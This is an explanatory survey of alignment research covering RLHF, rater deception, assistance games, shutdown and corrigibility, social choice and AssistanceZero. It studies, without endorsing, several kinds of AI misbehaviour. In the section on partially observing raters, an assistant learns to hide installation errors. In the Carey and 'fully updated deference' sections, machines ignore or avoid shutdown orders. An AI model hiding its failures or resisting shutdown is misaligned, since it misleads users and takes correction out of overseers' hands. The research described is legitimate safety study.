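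A larger trial that measured the same things would have had the same fault. OpenAI planned to improve its trials and let more users try updates before release. But it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and let testers' judgement block a release even when the numbers look good. Blocking a release that users like, or testing it for flattery, puts somebody's view of what serves users above what users click. Defenders of the data view can answer that long-term satisfaction is also data, and that OpenAI had collected the wrong kind. But someone had to decide which kind was wrong, and could not do so from the ratings.

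### Raters who see only part of the work

People also reward the wrong thing when they can't see what a system did. In an early OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem, assuming a rater who sees some evidence of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two attempts by how good she expects each to be. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

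Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed and that a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if it is hidden, because she discovers it later. Showing errors is then worth 0.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 0. But the rater sees only a log. When it contains no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore values a blank log at −0.6, and hiding errors seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. The assistant learns to hide them. It would learn to show them only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above about 83%.

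Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a distrustful rater may assume that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to prove that it did the work by printing long logs, which the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues study the case where what a rater sees depends only on what happened. They prove that if the behaviour that scores highest under RLHF is not truly the best, the system must be making itself look better than it is, sacrificing too much real performance to avoid looking worse than it is, or both.

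Theory can help with this by supplying a better model of the rater. If developers know what she sees and what she believes about the rest, they can build both into the learning rule. In four small simulations where standard RLHF always learned the wrong behaviour, the corrected method found the best behaviour in three, though the team attributes one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. When two outcomes always look the same to the rater, her choices reveal only an average of what they are worth to her, so even a perfect model of her can't determine the value of each.

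Knowing what a rater believes is also difficult, since people don't hold beliefs about every file on a computer. Lang's team suggests modelling only what the rater expects about the things she cares about, and proves that small errors in the assumed beliefs do little harm if the comparisons would be enough to determine her preferences without those errors. A developer could instead pay for fewer judgements from people who have seen everything, which changes the evidence and needs no theory of belief.

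### A mistaken prior in an assistance game

Assistance games have a matching weakness. The robot that found papers on a desk asked before throwing them out because it put the chance that the owner wanted them gone at only 0.6. Suppose its designers mistakenly give it a prior of 0.99. Its calculation becomes:

- Throw the papers out: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7
- Ask, then do as she says: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 − 1 = 8.9

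The robot throws them out without asking. If the true chance is still 0.6, throwing them out is worth −2 on average and asking is worth 5, so the robot loses an average of seven points each time. It maximises expected utility correctly but uses the wrong probabilities.

The owner's objection may not be enough to correct the robot. Suppose she sees it reach for the papers and tells it to stop, and the robot assumes that she misspeaks 1% of the time. If its prior probability that she wants the papers gone is 0.99, her objection lowers that probability to 0.5, and the robot stops. If the prior is 0.999, the probability falls only to 0.91. Throwing the papers out then still has an expected value of about 7.3, so the robot treats her objection as a slip and carries on.

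*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a harsher case, in which the person's instructions cannot help. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus belongs, in which case the machine assigns the −50 outcome a value of +54. The faulty machine therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever the person says. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, so the game's expected value is negative whatever instructions the person gives.

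The person can also order a shutdown, which is worth 0 to both sides unless the designers change the machine's reward for it. Carey compares several ways to make the machine obey:

| How the designers handle shutdown | What happens |
|---|---|
| The machine obeys if it expects shutdown to be best | The faulty machine ignores the order |
| They hard-code obedience | Shutdown works, and the person can secure an average of 0.9 |
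| They hard-code obedience, but the machine can avoid the situation in which she can give the order | The faulty machine avoids it |
| They add a large reward for shutting down | Sound machines shut down too, and nobody gains anything |
| They make shutdown worth as much to the machine as carrying on | Shutdown works if avoiding the order costs the machine a little, and fails if avoiding it gains a little |

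The off-switch theorem is still valid, but it assumes that the machine draws correct conclusions from what the person does, and a wrong reward function or prior violates that assumption. The misspecification results on inverse reinforcement learning describe how a machine acquires these errors. Carey adds that people want an off switch mainly for when everything else has gone wrong, including the programming.

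*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result about machines that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. The result assumes, among other conditions, that being switched off earns 0 for ever and that the machine's reward function scores some catastrophes above 0. Such a machine would prefer one of those catastrophes to being switched off.

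### When the machine has finished learning

A related objection applies even if the machine started with a sensible prior. The machine has less reason to wait for a person's instructions as it learns from her, and none once it has learned everything it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. It does little harm if the machine's conclusions are right, but if the machine has become confident of something false, it will stop deferring when she most needs to correct it.

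One reply is that a machine that has learned her preferences accurately should sometimes overrule her, as the driverless car should overrule the toddler. It may also keep obeying her after it has learned everything. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game machine shuts down on request if it can shut itself down, it has all the information on which she bases her request, and she never asks for a shutdown that would leave her worse off. But under these conditions the machine obeys because it has already reached the same conclusion. The proof doesn't protect her when the machine is wrong, which is the case that worries the critics.

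Designers could also keep the machine from becoming too certain by avoiding extreme priors, or by having it assume that people's wants change, so that last year's evidence never quite settles what someone wants today. This would have saved the papers on the desk. Carey answers that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with all possible worlds and values. Real systems will use approximations, and the sign error was in a part of the program that the machine did not treat as uncertain.

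In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine test its own model of the person instructing it. The machine obeys the person for a set number of steps, then checks how well the model predicts the person's instructions. This should catch a model that misdescribes the person's behaviour during the trial. According to Carey, though, a system that guards against only some kinds of error will still resist correction for the others.

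Some researchers train several reward models and trust a high score only where the models agree, which gives RLHF a rough version of the uncertainty that an assistance game has from the start. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation. It should work best on unfamiliar answers, where separately trained models tend to differ. If all the models learned from the same users, and those users favour flattery, every model will score flattery highly and comparing them won't reveal the error.

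Other approaches to shutdown don't rely on uncertainty. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes machines built to be indifferent to shutdown, and others that behave as if it will never happen. Carey would prefer a machine that obeys under weaker assumptions. For example, it might need only one small, verified module to work, even if its prior and reward function were wrong. His examples show that this is hard, because a faulty machine may avoid the situation in which the module takes effect. Such a module would not depend on how the machine had learned what people want, so a developer could use it with either a reward model or an assistance game.

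## Whether one utility function can represent what people want

Reward models and assistance games both use a single score, so most researchers in both camps assume that everything people want fits on one scale. That assumption can fail because a person may be unable to rank two options, or because different people may rank them differently.

### Options that a person cannot rank

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If she were indifferent, an extra $500 for staying would make her prefer to stay, and it probably wouldn't. This preferential gap violates the completeness axiom, and a utility function would misdescribe her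 whether it gave the two options equal or unequal numbers.

Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that about half the participants in two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that gaps in people's preferences are real, though some inconsistent choices may be mistakes.

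What a person wants also depends on when and where someone asks. The experiments with gambles measured such effects, and Lambert notes that raters' preferences drift during labelling and afterwards. Some changes are easy to handle. If a woman stops wanting a medicine because she has learned about its side effects, a system can aim for what she would want if better informed. But people also get used to having few choices, or take up an art so that they will come to appreciate it. In these cases, neither their earlier nor their later tastes are better informed. A system that serves only current tastes might also do so most easily by changing them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that developers set the training signal when they collect the data, so a deployed model keeps optimising for the preferences recorded then while its users change.

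### Money pumps and the rule that avoids them

Defenders of expected utility reply that preferential gaps expose a person to exploitation. Suppose the woman can stay and receive the $500. Someone offers to exchange this for emigration, and she accepts, since she prefers neither. She is then offered the chance to stay without the $500 instead, and may accept for the same reason. If she does, she has lost $500 and gained nothing. Johan Gustafsson used a money pump of this kind in 2022 to defend completeness, and then relied on completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms.

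Elliott Thornley answered in 2023 that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down staying with the $500, she refuses to stay without it. Sami Petersen developed this into a formal rule that protects anyone with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Under this rule, her choice depends on the past. A woman who never had the chance to get the $500 could accept the second exchange, although she faces the same options. Gustafsson assumes that a rational person considers only the future, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies count against that assumption. A defender could still point out that after the first exchange she acts like someone who prefers emigrating to staying without the money, so the gaps in her preferences may close as she makes choices.

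Money pumps are an argument about how a person or a machine should choose, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have other objections to expected utility as a standard. For many utility functions, finding choices that satisfy the axioms takes an infeasible amount of computation, so a machine with limited resources may do better by ignoring the axioms. The standard also rules out little unless someone restricts what utility can depend on, since even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function. And it doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

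A single scale can also give a machine unwanted incentives. If an assistant can score 9 points on a simple request and 5 on a hard one, and tries to maximize its monthly total, it has a reason to persuade its user to make simple requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that has complete preferences about how to handle any given series of requests but no preference between one series and another. It would then have no reason to influence what the user asks for. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a large system.

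### Utility as an approximation

A weaker defence of utility than the money-pump argument is that consistent trade-offs avoid waste even when nobody is trying to exploit inconsistent ones. Suppose a travel assistant spends $50 to save its user an hour on one trip but refuses to spend $10 to save her an hour on another. If the hours matter equally to her, the opposite choices would have saved the same time for $40 less. But the hours may not matter equally, for example if the first was the hour before a funeral, and then the choices only seem inconsistent.

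A utility function is also compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a complete list of a person's comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Expected utility with a learned utility function predicted choices between gambles fairly well, so the approximation can be quite good when outcomes are sums of money.

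For decisions that people find hard, a designer could give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number, which is one method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention. If staying is worth between 3 and 8 and emigrating between 4 and 6, the ranges overlap, and adding 0.1 to the value of staying doesn't change that. An assistant could then present both options and leave the choice to the woman, while still ruling out a third option worth between 0 and 1. The drawback is that the designer has to estimate more quantities from the same choices.

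They also sketch a three-stage model of how people choose. A person evaluates the options by separate values, such as freedom and security, weighs these values against each other as far as she is willing to, and then decides. Language models might supply the meaning of words such as "freedom" within this structure. This proposal is also theory-driven, but it does not require every choice to have a best answer.

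### Standards for an assistant in place of preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 79% did not define values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The sample leans towards such methods because it includes only papers that cite four well-known works on training systems with human preferences.

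Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align a system with standards suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant would not assume that it knows what the user wants, or pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better. It would give the user's lasting values priority over a passing request, let those values change without manipulating the user, and refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate the standards.

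They argue that RLHF already works this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. A worker who judges which of two answers is more truthful is applying a standard, not reporting which one she would enjoy, and her choice is evidence of what that standard requires. The Skywork experiment fits this reading, since its most useful labels came from annotators who followed a written protocol.

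Under the proposal, an assistant still has to learn what each user wants. To respect the values of the man in the café, it has to find out whether he is on a diet. The proposal doesn't remove the single score either, because developers usually train a system to meet several standards by combining them into one reward, and somebody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a little less risk of harm.

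More recent papers disagree about how far the standards should go. *Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that standards suited to a role may sometimes override preferences, to support people's relationships and institutions. *Position* (2026) agrees that AI systems should not simply match preferences, but rejects negotiation as the remedy. An agreement between parties with harmful values may endorse those values, so this paper puts a non-negotiable minimum ahead of any agreement and accepts that this rules out many preferences people actually have. Critics can ask who sets the minimum, which is the question negotiation was meant to answer. Li raises the practical difficulty that negotiation depends on groups having the means to work out and express what they value.

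### When raters want different things

Suppose every rater has a perfectly good utility function, but the functions differ. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many alignment researchers use to justify adding them up. If every person and the machine satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and if the machine prefers an option whenever everyone does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

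U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. He argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should imagine being equally likely to be anyone. But equal weights mean little unless the utilities are on a common scale, since multiplying one person's utilities by 10 would give that person ten times the influence.

Assume that someone has solved this problem, and that 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A while 40% strongly prefer answer B:

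| Raters | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and a reward model scores it higher, even though B is worth more than six times as much on average. Each comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so asking a million more raters from the same population would only confirm that 60% prefer A.

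Random errors can reveal some of the missing information, because people waver more when they care less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A only 73% of the time, while the second almost always picks B, so B wins 56% of all comparisons. But if everyone were twice as consistent, the first group would pick A 88% of the time, and A would win again with 53%, leading the system to the worse answer.

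In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as which group the rater belongs to. They showed that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of its comparisons it wins.

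The choice of answers to compare can decide which one wins the Borda count. Suppose the developer adds an answer C that everyone likes less than B, but that the 40% who prefer B to A also like more than A. If raters make no errors and see each pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of those against A and all of those against C, or 70% overall, so the reward model now ranks B first even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A different third answer could have increased A's lead.

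### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's "distortion". Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2.5 means that users may get only 40% of the average utility that was possible. Choosing A in the 60/40 example gives a ratio of 4/0.6, or about 6.7.

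Their analysis makes several assumptions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with the same β, which measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. There is a single prompt, and the number of raters is unlimited. If each of them gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

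when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5, and 5 for β = 10.

The proof describes a population in which no amount of comparison data can identify the answer with the highest average utility. Let β be 5, and suppose that 4.8% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special answer 0 and each of the others 0.02. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority picks the alternative only slightly more than half the time. The special answer therefore wins exactly half of its comparisons, as every other answer does, even though its average utility is 0.048 and theirs is 0.019.

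Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RLHF, achieves this best possible guarantee. It learns how often each answer beats each other answer, instead of giving each answer a single score. It then looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average, as judged by a randomly chosen rater. The method allows for cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can represent.

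RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If training doesn't limit how far the system can move from the original language model, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 for β = 5. For large β, the distortion can reach at least roughly β. Developers usually do set a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same problem in this analysis.

The failure arises when most of the developer's comparisons include an answer that the system can't give. Suppose nearly every comparison involves an excellent answer C that the original language model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rare ones between A and B badly. Since the system has to stay close to the original model, it can choose only between A and B, and may pick the much worse one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared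 answers come from the original model, which is closer to ordinary practice.

Nash learning has an advantage in the worst case, but not necessarily in every case. With two answers and error-free raters, both it and RLHF choose A in the 60/40 example. After the developer adds C, Nash learning still chooses A, which wins 60% of comparisons against either B or C, while RLHF switches to B and does better. Assuming that everyone has the same β is also a strong assumption, because it treats a decisive person as someone who cares more.

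### Giving different people different answers

Supporters of learning from data can object that the 60/40 problem exists only because everyone must get the same answer. If the 60% get A and the 40% get B, average utility rises to 4.6. Each person gets the answer she prefers, so nobody has to compare one group's utilities with the other's.

This requires a reward model that depends on the user. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed one that infers a hidden description of each user from a few of that user's comparisons and adjusts its scores to fit. This is difficult because there are few choices to learn from for any one person, as in the individual track of the 2018 choice competition.

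Grouping users reduces the data each person has to provide. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that needs only one comparison per user and a list of groups, which may overlap. It learns one policy that depends on a user's groups, and gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the population. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the system is free to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. If group membership gives no information about what people like, the old limit still applies.

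The team tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by age, gender, coffee expertise and similar traits. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. In another test, a language model playing 16 personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for whichever group fared worst, so lower is better.

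| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no learning | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Learning from everyone's comparisons raised coffee drinkers' average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups, and for the worst-served drinkers it was worse than handing out coffees at random. Random choice did badly on the second test partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the test shows what informative groups can achieve, not how easily a developer would find them.

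Another approach is to replace each score with a distribution. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell trained a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that raters disagree or are applying different standards. They reported that this helped make a chatbot harder to trick into giving harmful answers. But the distribution comes from the same comparisons, so it can't show how strongly the 40% prefer B if those raters always choose B.

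Developers could also ask raters how much better one answer is than the other. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Developers usually discard such ratings before training. Keeping them would help in the 60/40 example if "much better" means roughly the same to everyone.

Wider sampling can make raters more representative, but it doesn't resolve disagreement within the population. If the population prefers A by 60 to 40 but the paid raters divide 90/10, better recruitment will correct the proportions, but even a perfectly representative sample would still divide 60/40. Sampling has plenty of room for improvement, since only 29 of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed gave the number of raters, and it was usually below 100.

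### Choosing a rule for combining preferences

With each of these remedies, developers still have to decide how much each person's preferences should count. Given a distribution of scores, they could pick the answer with the highest average, the one that most people prefer, or the one that is least bad for the person who likes it least. Social choice theory studies such rules for combining individual preferences into a collective decision. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In 2024, Lambert and other researchers argued that social choice theory should guide how developers use feedback from people who disagree.

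More data can't replace social choice theory, because the same comparisons lead to different winners under the Borda count and Nash learning. But social choice theory is about how to combine people's preferences, not how each person chooses, so a developer can combine preferences by a carefully argued rule while a neural network with no psychological assumptions predicts what each person prefers. Gölz and colleagues also need a theory of individual choice, since their guarantees hold only if individuals follow the Bradley–Terry model.

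Giving each user a personal answer avoids the need for such a rule only when that answer doesn't affect anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and a personal reward model would correctly predict that each of them wants one. But the writers who own the stories may not be among the users, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving these writers a veto.

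## Whether assistance games can be scaled up

An assistance game starts from one person's reward function, so it doesn't specify how to combine many people's preferences. Even for one person, researchers long thought the calculations impossible outside toy problems. The robot that found papers on a desk had to consider only two possible wishes and three options. In a longer task, everything the owner does changes the probability of each wish, and the robot has to plan for everything she might do. If she can do any of ten things at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps.

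Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a later method reduced the computation exponentially but was still too slow to use during a task. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work mostly used small two-dimensional grids with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. An assistance game also needs a model of the human, and a bad model could produce an assistant that works only with people who behave as the model predicts.

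### Helping people build houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a far larger game, based on the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the goal, a transparent blueprint of a house. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each can hold one of ten block types, counting air. The team puts the number of possible goal houses at about 10⁴⁰⁰. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

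Once the team had fixed a human model, the game became a single-agent planning problem (a POMDP), by Shah's theorem. They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. A simulated person working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the PPO assistant, the person did about as much work as before, and the assistant contributed nothing.

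An assistant that doesn't know the goal usually guesses wrong. If one guess in ten is right, placing a block scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so early in training the assistant most readily learns to leave the blocks alone. The shared reward also depends on what the person does, which obscures the effect of the assistant's actions. The team raised the assistant's contribution to 7% of the house by rewarding it only for its own actions and adding a separate incentive to place correct blocks. But an assistant with a private reward is no longer playing an assistance game, and the team warns that it might keep the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

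Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves by tree search, simulating possible continuations and favouring those that turn out well. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules of the game. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which actions will earn points, so AssistanceZero trains a network to estimate both. The network has four outputs:

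- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks
- how much reward is still to come
- which block type belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the person will do next

The search uses the last two in place of information it lacks. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. The network makes a separate prediction for each of the 1,100 positions, so it doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These predictions are enough to calculate the expected points because the game scores each block separately.

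With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the team switched off the search after training, so its lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at each move. A version without memory didn't help at all, presumably because the person's earlier actions give the best clues to the goal.

### Comparing human models

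To find a good human model, the team recorded five people over 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The team compared eight models, four of which are shown in the table. The misfit is the cross-entropy for people building alone, where lower is better. Binz and colleagues used the same measure for Centaur.

| Human model | How it chooses | Misfit | House completed after 10 minutes |
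|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward maximiser | Trained with PPO to earn points, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner | Trained with AlphaZero to earn points | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitator | Copies the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitator that plans | Searches for actions that earn points and that people are likely to take | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | | 80% |

A misfit of 1.89 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 15% to the person's actual action, and a misfit of 1.98 means 14%. The planner typically assigned it about one in 940, and the noisy reward maximiser, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, about one in 200,000. Choosing at random among the game's 20,000 or so actions would score about 9.9, so the noisy reward maximiser did worse than random guessing. A different level of noise might have fitted better, but both the noisy reward maximiser and the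 planner, which are based on near-optimal choice, also built much faster than people do.

The imitator predicted single actions best but built too slowly. Small errors probably accumulate when it plays by itself, because an odd move leads to a situation that no recorded person faced, where it has nothing to copy. Centaur had similar trouble generating a whole series of choices. Adding a search for points keeps the model moving towards the goal. It matches human pace partly because the team tried several balances between imitation and planning and chose one that fitted both people's actions and their speed.

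They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the two near-optimal models did worst, and those trained with planning imitators did best overall.

These results count against the theory of choice that researchers usually build into assistance games, but they don't favour data alone. The best model assumed, as theory does, that people work towards a goal, and learned from data how they do so. The assistant also still relies on theory, since it chooses actions by their expected reward. Expected utility seems to work better here for designing the assistant than for describing people.

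The researchers had assigned each participant a house, so they knew what the person wanted and could learn how people behave when they want it. Developers rarely have that advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result concerns an observer who has to simultaneously infer what people want and how they act on it.

### Tests against other assistants and with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues used the planning imitator as the simulated person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current practice. One learned to predict people's next actions and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other was trained further to copy the experienced helper's recorded actions, a step similar to the imitation stage that usually precedes RLHF.

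| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Prediction | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human player. None of the helpers had seen the house. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections impressed them. In one example on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the assistant builds the walls one block too high, and when the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it helps remove the rest.

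The study does not show that assistance games beat RLHF, because it has no full RLHF baseline. The team says it left one out because raters would struggle to judge single actions, such as whether stepping left was better than stepping up, and because imitation alone can come close to RLHF in language models. The imitation-trained assistant also had only nine sessions with a human helper to learn from, whereas AssistanceZero practised in simulation with exact scores. Some of the gap between the two assistants may come from that difference in training rather than from treating the person as a player.

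The human models are based on equally little data. People who build a house from a blueprint are also unusually clear about what they want, and counting the blocks in the right place measures their success, which has no equivalent for an essay or a career decision. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, which gave the assistant a roughly correct prior. The experiment therefore hardly tested the danger Carey describes, a machine that starts with the wrong beliefs about what people want.

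### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee that its policy is close to the best one. The learning rules of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have such a guarantee, but for a simpler game. In each round of that game, the person sees what she currently wants and takes one action, the assistant responds with one action, and both see the reward.

Suppose a person can press one of 20 buttons, and the assistant has to decide which of ten drinks each button should bring. There are 10²⁰ possible arrangements, but returns diminish as the assistant assigns more buttons. If the first button already brings tea, a second button for tea adds nothing, and a button for coffee helps only on days when the person would rather have coffee. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient methods can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e of their maximum, which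 is the source of the team's 63% guarantee. Even if one designer controls both players, no efficient method can guarantee more unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are the same, and most theorists believe they are different.

The two players also have to learn a common code without talking about it. Under the proposed strategy, the human rarely changes code, so that the assistant can keep up. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average shortfall from the 63% guarantee takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree beforehand on how to signal a change of code.

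These results alone don't make large assistance games practical. The computing time is polynomial in the number of possible wants, which is too long when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. A real person would also have to follow the learning rule designed for her. The team leaves open the case of a long task with one fixed goal, such as the Minecraft assistant's. The hardness proof doesn't rule out good assistants either, because it concerns the worst case. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example belongs to a class of games that a robot can solve exactly in one step, and houses have regularities that a network can learn.

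### Deciding when to ask a question

Language models often start work before they know what the user wants. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests from simulated users, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a toy excavator. After the conversation, each model had to pick the intended task from 15 candidates. On average, the models succeeded in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks, while people reached 48% in the same setting. GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking and committed to a task after one or two turns. The team set the models to reason as little as possible, so these figures may understate their ability.

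Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat such a conversation as an assistance game. Their method, REVOIR, needs no further training of the language model and doesn't try to solve the whole game. At each turn it does the following:

1. The language model writes several guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation.
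2. For each question it might ask, the model simulates the answers that users with these different wants would give, and estimates how good its best response would then be.
3. The method asks if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of reading and answering the question. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a user asks how long it takes to get from London to Paris, and the assistant puts the probability that she means by train at 70% and by plane at 30%. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Answering at once has an expected score of 0.7 and asking first scores 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, which also subtracts 0.1, answering at once has an expected score of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant should answer without asking. An assistant that always resolves its uncertainty before answering would ask in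 both cases.

The assistant therefore maximises expected utility, the same theoretical rule the household robot followed. But it predicts what people will do by having a language model trained on text play the user, instead of using a formula such as Boltzmann rationality.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR was more accurate than the same models with ordinary reasoning, which seldom asked for clarification. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer did not reliably improve its answers, and above a low reasoning setting it asked very few questions. Methods that choose questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In tests with a small Llama model where users could correct the assistant,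 only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

In a second test, an assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

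All these users were simulated, so the results don't show that real people would find the questions worthwhile. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be useful because its answer makes a better question possible. For example, knowing whether a present is for a child may not settle what to buy, but it helps the assistant choose what to ask next.

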